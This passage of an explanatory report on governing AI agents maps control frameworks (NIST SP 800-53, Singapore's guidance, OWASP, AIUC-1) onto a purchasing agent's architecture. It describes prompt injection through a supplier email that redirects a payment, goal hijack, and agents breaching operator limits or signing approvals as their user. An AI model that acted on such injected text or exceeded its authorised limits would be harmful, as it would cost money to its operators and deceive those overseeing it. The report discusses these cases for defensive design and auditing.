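Dana's phone call to the supplier is a confirmation through another channel, which is only a level 2 control, so a company that doesn't consider its purchasing agent high-risk could leave out the call. ARC also has a level 0 control that requires a person to confirm high-impact or irreversible actions by agents that choose their own tools. Under that control, Dana would see the payment but might approve it without phoning anyone.

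The register's definition of an unauthorised transaction also fits the supplier's email badly. It covers transactions outside the agent's approved thresholds, roles or limits, but a payment of 480 euros is within the limit of 500. The register lists prompt injection through files or data as a separate risk, under a different capability. To find the danger, the company has to consider the agent's ability to read email together with its ability to pay. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from combined capabilities can remain after a company applies the controls.

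Whether the company checks the two scores separately or multiplies them can also change which risks stay on the list. Suppose it rates the theft of payment credentials at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. In the 2025 paper, a risk has to reach both thresholds, so thresholds of 3 and 3 would exclude this one. GovTech Singapore writes the threshold as 3 × 3 in its guide for developers. If the company reads this as multiplication, the risk scores 10, which is above 9, and stays on the list.

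### Flexible guidance or binding minimum rules

The case studies show that companies can adopt IMDA's measures in everyday work, but not that the measures reduce harm. Most of the reported gains are in time or money. Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, reports that its agent cut the work on a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Companies volunteered their own cases, and several sell the technology they describe. To test whether Dayos's tiers prevent harm, a researcher would need to know how often the company wrongly granted access before and after the change, or compare it with a similar company that doesn't use tiers. ARC also lacks evidence that it reduces harm, and Khoo and colleagues list it as having "no empirical evaluation yet".

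Supporters of flexible guidance can point out that IMDA revised its framework after four months, while the EU had to postpone binding duties partly because technical standards weren't ready. Agents also differ so much that a single rule on approvals could be too strict for password resets and too lax for payroll. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes Singapore's approach as setting guardrails while leaving room for innovation. Companies helped write the framework and publicly backed it, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. Their experience probably made the advice more practical, but companies that sell or use agents also have an interest in keeping it voluntary.

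The main argument for binding rules is that an agent's mistakes can harm people who had no say in its safeguards. If the purchasing agent pays a stranger, Dana's employer loses the money and has good reason to prevent a repeat. But if a recruitment agent treats applicants unfairly, or a payroll agent leaks bank details, much of the harm falls on the applicants and employees. The companies most likely to skip voluntary measures are also unlikely to submit case studies about them.

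Existing law gives those people some protection, but usually after the harm has occurred and only if someone can establish what happened. That may be impossible if the agent logged in as an employee or the company kept no record of what the agent did. Separate identities for agents and reliable records of their actions are therefore the best candidates for minimum legal requirements. They make existing law easier to enforce, and companies would need them whichever model they used. The case for legally requiring a set number of approvals or particular tests is much weaker, because nobody has yet measured which of those requirements prevent harm.

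## Control catalogues and NIST's planned overlay for agents

A law can require companies to give each agent its own identity and keep reliable records of its actions, but auditors would still need to know what makes a record reliable. Security staff usually take such definitions from a control catalogue.

The best-known catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. It lists about a thousand safeguards, grouped into 20 families, against threats such as hostile attacks, human error and natural disasters. US federal agencies must apply it, and many companies do so voluntarily. NIST plans an overlay that adapts the catalogue to AI agents but hasn't yet published a draft.

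### How a control is built

AC-6, the sixth control in the access control family, covers least privilege. The control statement requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The discussion below it explains the requirement without adding to it.

Enhancements make a control stricter or more specific. One of them, AC-6(7), requires the organisation to review people's privileges regularly and remove those they no longer need. The organisation decides how often to do the review and which roles it covers. One company might review everyone who can make payments every three months, while another might review system administrators once a year. Both could truthfully claim to have implemented AC-6(7), so the claim means little unless they also state the frequency and roles.

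A companion publication, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into statements that an assessor can judge true or false by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing the system. For AC-6(7), the assessor might read the record of the last review, ask the reviewer how they decided, and try to use a permission that the review removed.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST has chosen three starting sets of controls, called baselines, one each for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high damage.

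### What an overlay changes

A baseline doesn't depend on what a system does, so the same controls apply to a payroll database and a weather model. An overlay adjusts them to one kind of system. According to NIST, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set the values that controls leave open. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), written for supercomputers, starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls.

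In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline that covers predictive AI systems, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST's method is to match known attacks on AI systems to controls in SP 800-53, identify the controls that an organisation on the moderate baseline should already have, and tailor them to the use case.

For example, RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, lets the organisation decide how often to scan, and the outline suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at further intervals based on risk. For AC-6, the least-privilege control, the outline adds a discussion that extends the principle to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests that automated services shouldn't share identities.

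The outline covers 11 sample controls. It gives all 11 a new discussion and suggests a value for one, but changes none of the requirements. NIST calls the selection incomplete, so later drafts may go further. If the agent overlay followed the same pattern, it would mostly offer advice, and an auditor can check a payment limit of 500 euros much more easily than a suggestion to consider the agent's permissions.

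### The state of the agent overlay

NIST's web page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents working together, and AI developers. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the 2025 concept paper's single-agent examples include an office assistant that creates calendar entries. DHInsights, another trade site, places coding assistants in the same category. Dana's purchasing agent would also fit there until it hands payments to a second agent, when the multi-agent use case would apply.

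NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep their wording, and the use cases are unchanged.

The January outline puts both agent use cases in one volume, NISTIR 8605D, which is planned for release last, after an overview and the volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and developers. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The outline moved the first two drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project page, as updated in October, shows neither draft, nor any on agents. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, but the delays so far make that look optimistic.

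Some of the groundwork for an agent volume now exists. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents and has a separate index for them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. The outline's method starts from the 2025 edition of this taxonomy, so the new edition would be the natural basis for NISTIR 8605D.

Starting from attacks, however, can miss failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent paying an invoice twice or splitting one to get under a limit. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers this kind of failure. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing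 for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

### Four controls for the purchasing agent

Dana's company doesn't have to wait for NISTIR 8605D, because it can tailor the existing controls itself. The second column of this table paraphrases SP 800-53. The tailoring and the tests are illustrative, not NIST's text.

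| Control | Requirement | Possible tailoring | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | The agent reads email only from suppliers with open orders. It can pay each invoice once, up to 500 euros, to the account on file | Request 501 euros, a second payment of one invoice, and a payment to a test account |
| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | Chosen services and applications must prove their identity before they communicate | The agent, the mailbox, the order system and the payment server have separate credentials. The agent never uses Dana's login | Send one request with an expired credential and one with a copied token but no private key |
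| AU-3, Content of Audit Records | Records must establish what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved | Extra fields hold the delegation chain, the rule applied, the approver and the material the agent had read | Pick 20 payments and trace each one to Dana's request from the records alone |
| AU-10, Non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions | The actions are payments, approvals and changes to supplier accounts. Dana and the agent sign with different keys | Change the amount in a copy of a signed approval and see whether verification fails |

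A company that relied on the moderate baseline would have AC-6 and AU-3 but miss AU-10, which appears only in the high baseline, and IA-9, which appears in none of the three baselines. This is reasonable for ordinary office software, since a person usually logs in and the system can record that person's name. An agent acts between the person and the payment server, so the company needs to know which program made the request. An overlay for agents should add AU-10 and IA-9.

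Least privilege is the control that depends most on the company's knowledge of its own work. AC-6 leaves the company to work out what access each task requires, and the base control has no blank to fill in for an amount or an account, so the company has to add these limits itself. It could also use AC-6(7) to require a review of privileges every three months and after each change of model or tools, because a new tool can make an existing permission more dangerous.

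The extra audit fields can be specified under AU-3(1), an enhancement in the moderate baseline that lets an organisation list further information its records must contain. Without it, a record could satisfy AU-3 by stating that the purchasing agent paid 480 euros at 10:03 and that the payment succeeded, even if it omitted that the agent had just read an email about a new bank account.

AU-10 already covers a process acting for a person, but a signature only shows that somebody or something used a key. If Dana approves payments in a browser that the agent can also operate, the agent might sign as Dana, and the evidence would wrongly point to Dana. Dana's key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a phone. The approval should also include the amount and account number, so nobody can reuse it for another payment.

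*SentinelAgent* (2026) applies SP 800-53 to agents more broadly. It looks for every control that bears on a step in delegation, such as issuing a token, narrowing a permission or calling a tool, and finds 20. These include AC-6 and AU-3 but omit AU-10, on non-repudiation, even though delegation makes it harder to establish who did what. Some of its readings are also doubtful. For example, it reads AC-5, on separation of duties, as requiring at least two agents for high-risk operations. But two agents on the same model may share a weakness, and in the experiments with teams of Claude agents, approval by a second agent didn't reliably make the work safer. For a payment to a new account, the second party should be a person or a fixed rule.

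### Three other lists

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, publishes a catalogue written for AI from the start. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the July update, which has 247 control objectives. Thirteen of them form a domain on protecting models from threats such as prompt injection and theft of their weights. The matrix assigns responsibility for controls and comes with separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud companies, AI customers and firms that run services in between. If Dana's employer buys the agent, it is an AI customer.

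OWASP, an open-source security community, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) presents the list as a starting point for people who build or defend agents, drawn up with more than 100 experts. The first risk listed is goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. Others include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The supplier's email could involve several of these risks at once by changing the agent's goal, leading it to misuse the payment tool, and perhaps persuading Dana to approve the result.

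The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The company seeking certification would show the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the agent's transaction limits and the records of its tool calls. An independent tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its role.

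| | AI Controls Matrix | OWASP Top 10 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Secure AI systems and the cloud services beneath them | Direct attention to the most serious risks | Certify particular agents |
| Unit | Control objective | Risk, with suggested mitigations | Requirement, with evidence and tests |
| Size | 247 objectives in 18 domains | 10 risks | Six domains |
| Means of checking | A questionnaire of 320 questions, or an outside audit | None | An outside audit with technical tests |

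The catalogues' sizes aren't comparable, since one OWASP risk may call for dozens of controls. A longer list isn't necessarily more thorough about agents either. Much of the AI Controls Matrix covers subjects such as data centres, encryption and staff devices, which AIUC-1 mostly leaves to other standards. An AIUC-1 certificate for the purchasing agent would therefore be little evidence of whether an intruder could get into the supplier records.

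All three lists treat prompt injection and weak identity controls as serious problems, and all three favour restricting what an agent can reach. These points are consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. For Dana's company, the more useful differences concern who approves a payment. In AIUC's refund example, human approval is an optional supplemental control, so an agent could pass the audit and still pay invoices that no one has reviewed. That may be sensible for small routine bills, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether a person approves payments.

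### Where the lists are thin

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several agents, on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic security project, which is broader than its Top 10, came first overall with 65.3 per cent coverage. Yet the study also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category of threat. The two statements fit together if the percentage is a share of the available points, because

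65.3% × 3 = 1.96,

which is just under the average of 2 that the study sets as the minimum. On this reading, the leading framework touches on most threats but treats many of them superficially. The frameworks scored worst on non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently on the same input, with a mean of 1.23. Data leakage was next at 1.34. A language model helped to draw up the threats and experts then checked them, so the exact scores depend partly on how the model divided the subject. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches a similar view by reading the literature. It finds less mature coverage of enforcing limits on actions and of interaction among agents than of what agents perceive and how they reason.

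Control catalogues are poorly suited to permissions that change during a task. Under AC-6(7), a company reviews privileges at set intervals, whereas an agent under Progent may get new rules several times in one afternoon. In its outline, NIST expects the permissions of people and programs to change, but over the life of a model, from training to maintenance. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment after a change to an agent's permissions or approval thresholds, which would be unworkable if applied to every new rule.

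One solution is AIUC's idea of an approved operating envelope. The company would have the outer limits assessed, for instance no payment above 500 euros and none to an account outside the supplier records. The agent's permissions could then change freely within those limits, and only a change to the limits would require a new assessment. Progent's generic rules, which the model can't override, could enforce these limits.

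Delegation is also hard to express. AC-6 covers a program acting for a user, which describes Dana and the purchasing agent. It doesn't state how to combine permissions when that agent passes the job to a payments agent with a limit of 5,000 euros. An assessor might check each agent separately, find that it has the permissions its job requires, and miss that the payments agent could exceed Dana's limit on Dana's behalf. AIUC wants systems to prevent or detect "unsafe delegation", but assessors need a way to test for it. Under Tallam's rule, they would give the second agent a higher limit than the first and check whether the payment server applies the lower one.

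Catalogues are weakest on reversing an agent's actions. SP 800-53's enhancement for transaction recovery, CP-10(2), covers restoring databases and similar systems after a failure. It could undo a half-finished entry in the company's accounts, but it couldn't retrieve 480 euros from a stranger's bank. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists one practice under recovery, verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. AIUC proposes that financial institutions track how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse a mistaken action. That is a good measure for refunds and bookings, but for actions that nobody can reverse, the company needs a preventive control, such as a delay before a first payment to a new account.

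### Controls that are present but don't work

A catalogue is most useful for finding what a company has forgotten. Staff designing a payment agent may never ask who can edit the supplier records. Going through SP 800-53, they would come to AC-5 and have to decide whether the clerk who changes a supplier's bank account may also approve payments to it. That decision affects the safety of Dana's payments more than most of the agent's settings do.

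Written controls also let different auditors repeat the same checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* pairs each control in the AI Controls Matrix with steps for the auditor. The first control requires a company to maintain audit policies and review them at least once a year. One of its steps is to confirm that the company's procurement policy includes audit requirements for vendors. Two auditors would probably agree on whether it does, but the policy may include these requirements even if nobody at the company has ever audited a vendor.

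SP 800-53 separates the strength of a safeguard from the confidence people can have in it. AIUC similarly distinguishes a control's design from whether it operates effectively. Human approval shows why both matter. Suppose the software signs and stores every approval that Dana gives. An auditor who samples the records will find an approval for every action they check. But if Dana has stopped reading the requests, dangerous ones will get through and the records will look just as complete.

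To detect this, the assessor has to send the system requests that it ought to refuse. How many depends on the control. A fixed rule in the payment software gives the same answer each time, so a few well-chosen amounts on either side of the limit are enough. A person or a model may answer differently each time. Suppose an assessor makes 50 independent attempts to get a forbidden payment past an automatic reviewer, and the reviewer blocks all of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be

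(1 − p)⁵⁰.

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 5.8 per cent, so a reviewer that lets through one forbidden payment in 17 could still produce the clean result. The result also applies only to the kinds of request the assessor thought of. An assessor who counts any payment below 500 euros as authorised would never test the diverted invoice.

Even a good test becomes outdated when the company changes the agent. An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and a supplier may release a new model in that time. Software can repeat some checks every day, such as whether an expired credential still works. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025) presents a draft method for identifying SP 800-53 controls that suit automated checks. Software can't as easily check whether Dana reads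 approval requests properly, although the company could occasionally insert a harmless test request.

AIUC also recommends outside assessors when a company lacks the independence or skill to test its own agent. AIUC has a commercial interest in this advice because it takes part in AIUC-1 assessments, but the advice is sound for a small company that bought its agent and has never seen the code. AIUC adds that the company, not the assessor, must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

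The evidence for these lists concerns what they cover. Nguyen and colleagues compared frameworks with a list of threats, and Bregkou compared the AI Controls Matrix with other frameworks. Neither study measures whether companies that adopt the controls lose less money or have fewer incidents. Simply comparing adopters with other companies could mislead, because a company that volunteers for an audit is probably more careful in other ways. Insurers that cover agents' mistakes are better placed to find out, because they could compare test results with later claims from companies of similar size that use agents for similar work.

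## Mapping existing rules and frameworks onto an architecture

Dana's company may face several of these documents at once. A customer might ask about SP 800-53, an insurer might ask about AIUC-1, and the finance department has its own rules. Many of the requirements overlap, so the company would like to build one safeguard and count it towards all the requirements that overlap. To do that, it needs a mapping, which is a documented statement of how an item in one framework relates to an item in another framework or to part of an architecture.

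### Five ways two requirements can relate

Many published mappings state only that two items are related, so a reader can't tell whether they are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one must be in place before the other. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, NIST IR 8477) sets out a more exact method. One of its options uses set theory and treats each requirement as the set of things needed to meet it. The examples in this table are illustrative.

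| Relationship | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Record every payment | Keep a log of all payments |
| Subset | Record every payment | Record every payment and approval |
| Superset | Record every payment and approval | Record every approval |
| Intersects | Record payments and approvals | Record approvals and emails |
| No relationship | Record every payment | Train staff once a year |

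If the first requirement is a subset of the second, a company that meets the second also meets the first. If they only intersect, the company still has to work out which parts of the first requirement the second doesn't cover.

The label also depends on whether the expert compares the wording of the two items, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two sentences intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if both words refer to the same people. Scarfone and colleagues therefore want each relationship to be listed with its basis of comparison, and each mapping to include a note on who should use it and why.

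### Why two partial matches don't make a third

Suppose the company already meets framework A. One published mapping shows that A intersects with B, and another shows that B intersects with C. These mappings don't establish that the company has met any part of C, because A and C may overlap with different parts of B.

| Framework | What the company must record |
|---|---|
| A | Payments and approvals |
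| B | Approvals and emails |
| C | Emails and deleted files |

A and B both require records of approvals, and B and C both require records of emails, but A and C have nothing in common. If C had instead required records of payments and approvals, it would still have overlapped with B, but it would have been identical to A. Knowing that A overlaps with B and B with C therefore doesn't show how much A and C overlap, if at all, so somebody has to compare them directly.

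Subset mappings can be chained, because if everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. But the chain fails if one mapping is based on wording and the other on results, because the two links then mean different things.

IR 8477 offers another mapping style that suits architectures better, because a component seldom equals a requirement. This style records that one item supports another, and can specify how. The supporting item may be one example of how to meet the requirement, an integral part of meeting it, or a prerequisite. Giving the purchasing agent its own login is a prerequisite, because the payment server can't apply the agent's lower limit without it.

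NIST used this style to map the functions of an example security architecture to SP 800-53. It labels the identity governance function as integral to AC-5, the control on separation of duties, because the function can manage permissions in a way that keeps duties separate. A company could install an identity governance product and still give one clerk two permissions that different people should hold. The mapping shows which function can support the control, but the company has to check separately that it has actually assigned permissions to keep duties separate.

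### What a machine-readable mapping adds

Most mappings are spreadsheets, which become outdated when either document changes. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's standard machine-readable format for security documents. According to NIST, its mapping model uses the set-theory terms to record relationships between controls without copying their text. A link can connect whole controls or single statements within them. A version of the schema published by lmodel also has fields for confidence, coverage and unmapped controls.

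If a regulator rewrites one paragraph, software can find every rule and test the company has linked to it. It can also list the requirements that have no link. The OSCAL Foundation (2025) describes a related use, connecting a company's existing technical safeguards to new requirements. The format doesn't make the links more accurate, though. If an expert wrongly marks two requirements as equal, every program that reads the file will repeat the mistake.

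### One set of controls for many laws

A company that maps each law to every other law soon has too many mappings to maintain, since ten laws already require 45. If it instead maps each law to one shared set of controls, it needs only ten.

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, built such a set at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. They first sorted risks into 15 types and 50 scenarios, drawing on lists from MIT, NIST and IBM. They then wrote at least one control for each scenario, more than 100 in total. Many overlapped because good documentation or monitoring reduces several risks at once, so the team merged them into 41 controls. Each is linked to between one and eight scenarios, with an average of 4.1.

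The framework also restates laws as short requirements and links them to the same controls. For example, the control on documenting AI systems addresses the risk that nobody understands a system's structure. It also helps meet the EU AI Act's technical documentation requirement and similar requirements in other laws and standards.

This arrangement could hide the chaining problem, because two laws linked to one control don't necessarily require the same thing. Eisenberg and colleagues address this with a "configuration", their term for the concrete tasks that a control requires in a given case. For instance, their control on fairness testing applies to many systems, but a New York City law linked to it also requires companies to calculate disparate impact, a measure of how unevenly a system's decisions affect different groups. A company covered by that law has to add the calculation to its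 task list, even if it has already completed the control for another law.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the framework by mapping it to Colorado's 2024 AI law. They report controls for 13 of 14 requirements, although their appendix lists only 12. The unmatched requirement was a duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination that a company discovers, so they added a 42nd control on responding to incidents. The test shows that the controls covered most of a law that hadn't shaped them, but it is weaker evidence of compliance because the people who wrote the controls also judged the matches. They acknowledge that nobody had independently assessed compliance and that they didn't measure how much any control reduces a risk. Most of their interviews were with their own colleagues.

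The Colorado law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Under the new law, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from January 2027 developers must give deployers technical documentation, both must keep compliance records for at least three years, and people can request human review of some adverse decisions. The framework already has controls for sharing documentation and for appeals, and the three-year period could become a task under an existing control. A company that had prepared for the old law would have to redo the links and some of the tasks but could probably keep most of its controls.

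Others object to what the framework leaves out. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) praises its coverage but argues that a control can be correctly mapped to a law and still not be enforced. The paper promotes its own method for checking who holds authority, but its objection doesn't depend on that method. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), which concerns transport systems, objects that such control libraries assume one organisation is in charge of everything. Dana's company has the same problem on a smaller scale if one supplier runs the agent and another runs the payment server.

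The suggested evidence for the framework's first control, on access to AI systems, includes written policies, configuration files, access logs and review documents. The company could produce all of these even if its agent had just paid a stranger. To prevent such a payment, the company has to continue the mapping down to a component that can block it.

### From a requirement to a component

Suppose a company's finance department has this policy: "Supplier payments must stay within limits, be approved by someone who did not enter the account, and be recorded." The company can map the policy onto an architecture in seven steps.

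1. **Split it into single duties.** This sentence contains three. If the company maps it as one item, a working spending limit could make the whole sentence look finished.
2. **Assign each duty to a function.** The limit belongs to permission scoping, the approval to oversight and the record to logging. Identity and delegation, and responsibility, are the other two functions.
3. **Choose an enforcement point.** It should have the necessary facts and still be able to stop the action. The payment gateway knows the amount, but only the approval service knows who is approving.
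4. **Write the rule.** It has to give a definite answer, including when a fact is missing.
5. **Name the evidence.** A component other than the agent should write it.
6. **Test the rule.** At least one request should pass and one should fail.
7. **Record what remains for people,** with the name of whoever is responsible.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) links every control in its taxonomy back to the clause it came from and forward to the evidence. An auditor can therefore trace a law to a log entry, and an engineer who wants to delete a puzzling rule can find out which law it came from.

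The table applies the steps to seven duties. The first two are company rules, the next three are tailored SP 800-53 controls, and the last two come from Singapore's framework.

| Duty | Function and enforcement point | Rule | Evidence | Test | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Permission scoping; payment gateway | All payments for one invoice total at most 500 euros | Running total in each payment record | Request 500 euros, 501 euros, and four payments of 500 for one invoice | Set the limit and review it |
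| Known suppliers only | Permission scoping; email and payment gateways | The recipient and the account match the supplier records | The record's version at the time | Use a test address and a test account | Check suppliers before adding them |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Oversight; approval service | Whoever last changed an account can't approve payments to it | Names of the editor and the approver | Have one clerk try both | Notice if two clerks share a login |
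| Separate identity for the agent (IA-9) | Identity and delegation; authorisation server | No payment token unless the agent proves its own identity | Token naming Dana and the agent | Request a token with Dana's password | Remove the agent's access when it retires |
| Complete payment records (AU-3) | Logging; payment gateway | No payment until the log store confirms the entry | The entry, with approver and rule | Disconnect the log store and request a payment | Investigate alerts and gaps |
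| Approval of irreversible actions | Oversight; approval service | A payment to a new account waits for Dana | Dana's signed answer | Propose a payment to a new test account | Phone the supplier on a known number |
| Training in the agent's common failures | Responsibility; none | None | Results of practice cases | Insert a false request | The whole duty |

The spending limit covers the whole invoice, so the gateway needs the running total that catches split payments.

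Software can't fully enforce the last duty, which requires Dana to recognise false requests. It could usefully suspend Dana's right to approve payments when a training certificate expires, but a valid certificate doesn't prove that Dana can spot a false request. The company can find that out only by testing Dana. Software can also only partly enforce the phone call. The approval service can hold the payment until Dana ticks a box confirming the call, but Dana could tick the box without phoning.

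Filling in every row doesn't make the agent safe. The false 499-euro invoice from a known supplier passes all six rules because none of them requires a matching delivery. A mapping covers only the dangers in its source documents, so the company should also check the table against the ways its own payments could go wrong.

### Rules that block and rules that raise an alarm

The separation of duties in the third row fits in a few lines of Cedar:

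```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"approvePayment",
    resource is Payment
)
when { principal == resource.accountEditor };
```

The principal is the person trying to approve the payment, and the account editor is the person who last changed the supplier's bank details. If they are the same person, Cedar denies the approval. Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, so the condition is safer in the rule that permits approvals. The test for this row should include a payment with no editor's name.

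Detection rules instead search logs for suspicious events and alert someone. Sigma is an open format for such rules, with a large public collection that companies can convert for their own monitoring software. One rule in the collection raises an alert when somebody stops, changes or deletes a log in CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in a customer's cloud account. If Dana's company keeps its records there, the rule would support the fifth row of the table by revealing an attempt to disable logging.

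Administrators also change logs for good reasons, so an alert isn't proof of wrongdoing and someone has to investigate it. The alert comes only after the event. For payments, the company needs the Cedar rule to prevent harm and the Sigma rule to detect when prevention has stopped working. A mapping that lists both as "controls" would hide this difference, and a company with ten alerts and no block could look better protected than one with a single block.

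### When one rule allows and another forbids

Rules from different documents will sometimes conflict. Suppose one rule permits payments of up to 500 euros to known suppliers, and another forbids payments to any account that changed in the past 30 days. An agent then tries to pay 480 euros to a known supplier whose account changed last week. Both rules apply, and Cedar denies the payment because a prohibition always overrides a permission, whatever order the rules are in.

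Because prohibitions override permissions, the security team can add a safeguard without reading every permission the finance team has granted. Exceptions are harder to add. If finance wants to allow 800 euros in December, a new permission has no effect as long as another rule forbids anything above 500. Somebody has to edit the prohibition, which is inconvenient but prevents a new permission from accidentally lifting a safeguard.

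Open Policy Agent, another widely used rule engine, lets the people who write its rules decide how to combine a permission with a prohibition. Two teams could make different choices, so a company that uses it should agree on one convention before translating laws into rules.

Giving prohibitions priority doesn't settle every conflict. A contract may oblige the company to pay within 14 days while the account rule holds the payment until Dana reaches the supplier. If the supplier doesn't answer for three weeks, the company breaks either the contract or its own rule. IR 8477 provides the label "contrary" for such pairs, which at least makes the conflict visible before it occurs. Somebody with authority over both duties then has to decide, and the software needs a record of who that is.

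### Rules that the agent consults before acting

All of these rules operate outside the agent. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting them inside the agent's reasoning. It compares an agent to an employee who knows the company's policies and considers them before acting, and so needs less supervision.

The rules form four layers. Global rules apply to every agent, workflow rules to one business process, agent rules to one agent's job, and situational rules only under certain conditions, such as a shortage of supplies. An action has to satisfy all the layers, and if rules conflict, the higher layer prevails. Before each call to the model, software retrieves the rules that apply and adds them to the agent's prompt, with a reason for each. The agent then writes out whether its planned action complies. It can proceed, correct the plan and check again, or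 pass the decision to a person.

The experiment used a system of four agents that forecast demand, order goods, contact suppliers and restock warehouses for a supermarket chain. Bandara and colleagues ran each of four scenarios ten times, with different wording.

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wants to read sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| An agent wants to place a $45,000 order, above a $10,000 limit | Ask a person | 9 of 10 |
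| A manipulated request leads an agent towards an unverified supplier | Choose a verified supplier | 9 of 10 |
| An agent wants to replace a supplier during a disruption | Ask a person | 10 of 10 |

The check took 0.65 seconds on average. Bandara and colleagues emphasise that all 19 requests for human approval were justified, but 20 runs required approval, so one order for $45,000 was never referred to a human. In both mistaken runs, the agent had the right rules and recognised the problem, but its reasoning still led to the wrong answer. With one failure in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be under 1 per cent or over 40 per cent.

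An ordinary program that compares 45,000 with 10,000 would have been right every time. Bandara and colleagues didn't test outside enforcement, so their experiment can't support their conclusion that putting rules in the agent's reasoning produces more consistent compliance than enforcing them from outside. Their argument from psychology is also weak. People who have absorbed a rule tend to follow it when nobody is watching, but a language model, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't absorb these rules and instead reads them afresh each time. The researchers also concede that injected text could lead the agent to break a rule, and they recommend a fixed outer check wherever the result has to be certain.

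One potential advantage of consulted rules is that an agent can apply a rule's purpose to a case its writer didn't foresee. Bandara and colleagues see this in the third scenario, but the rule there told agents to contact only suppliers in the verified registry, which plainly covers a supplier who isn't in it. A better test would be the user who asks for a tidy calendar and would regret some of the cancellations. No fixed rule can identify those meetings, but an agent that has read why the rule exists might at least ask the user about them.

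The rules in the experiment also show how one layer can make a rule in another redundant. A global rule requires human confirmation of every irreversible action and names purchase orders as an example. A workflow rule requires approval of orders above $10,000. The global rule already covers every order, so the $10,000 limit has no effect. If the global rule is read strictly, a manager would have to confirm even a $20 order for paper bags. Comparing the sets of orders the two rules cover would have revealed the redundancy, because the second set is a subset of the first.

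Dana's agent can use both approaches. The 500-euro limit and the supplier accounts belong in the payment gateway. The prompt can repeat them so that the agent doesn't waste time on requests that will fail. It can also add vaguer instructions, such as to be cautious when a supplier seems unusually rushed.

### How far language models can do the mapping

Mapping is slow work with long documents, so companies will want to use language models for it. Eisenberg and colleagues used Claude to group similar risks and look for gaps in the links between risks and controls. They had Claude and GPT-4o each draft guidance for every control, then merged the drafts by hand. One to three experts reviewed each result. The team judged the guidance sensible but did not report how often the experts had to correct it. The project therefore shows that models can produce a usable draft under supervision, but not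 how accurate they are.

The tests of Progent are a partial guide to the later step of turning a written purpose into a working rule. In those tests, rules written by a model stopped fewer attacks than rules written by hand. But the tests concerned the security of rules for single tasks, and a model that translates a law could make a different kind of mistake, such as turning a requirement to keep logs for "at least six months" into a rule that deletes them after six months.

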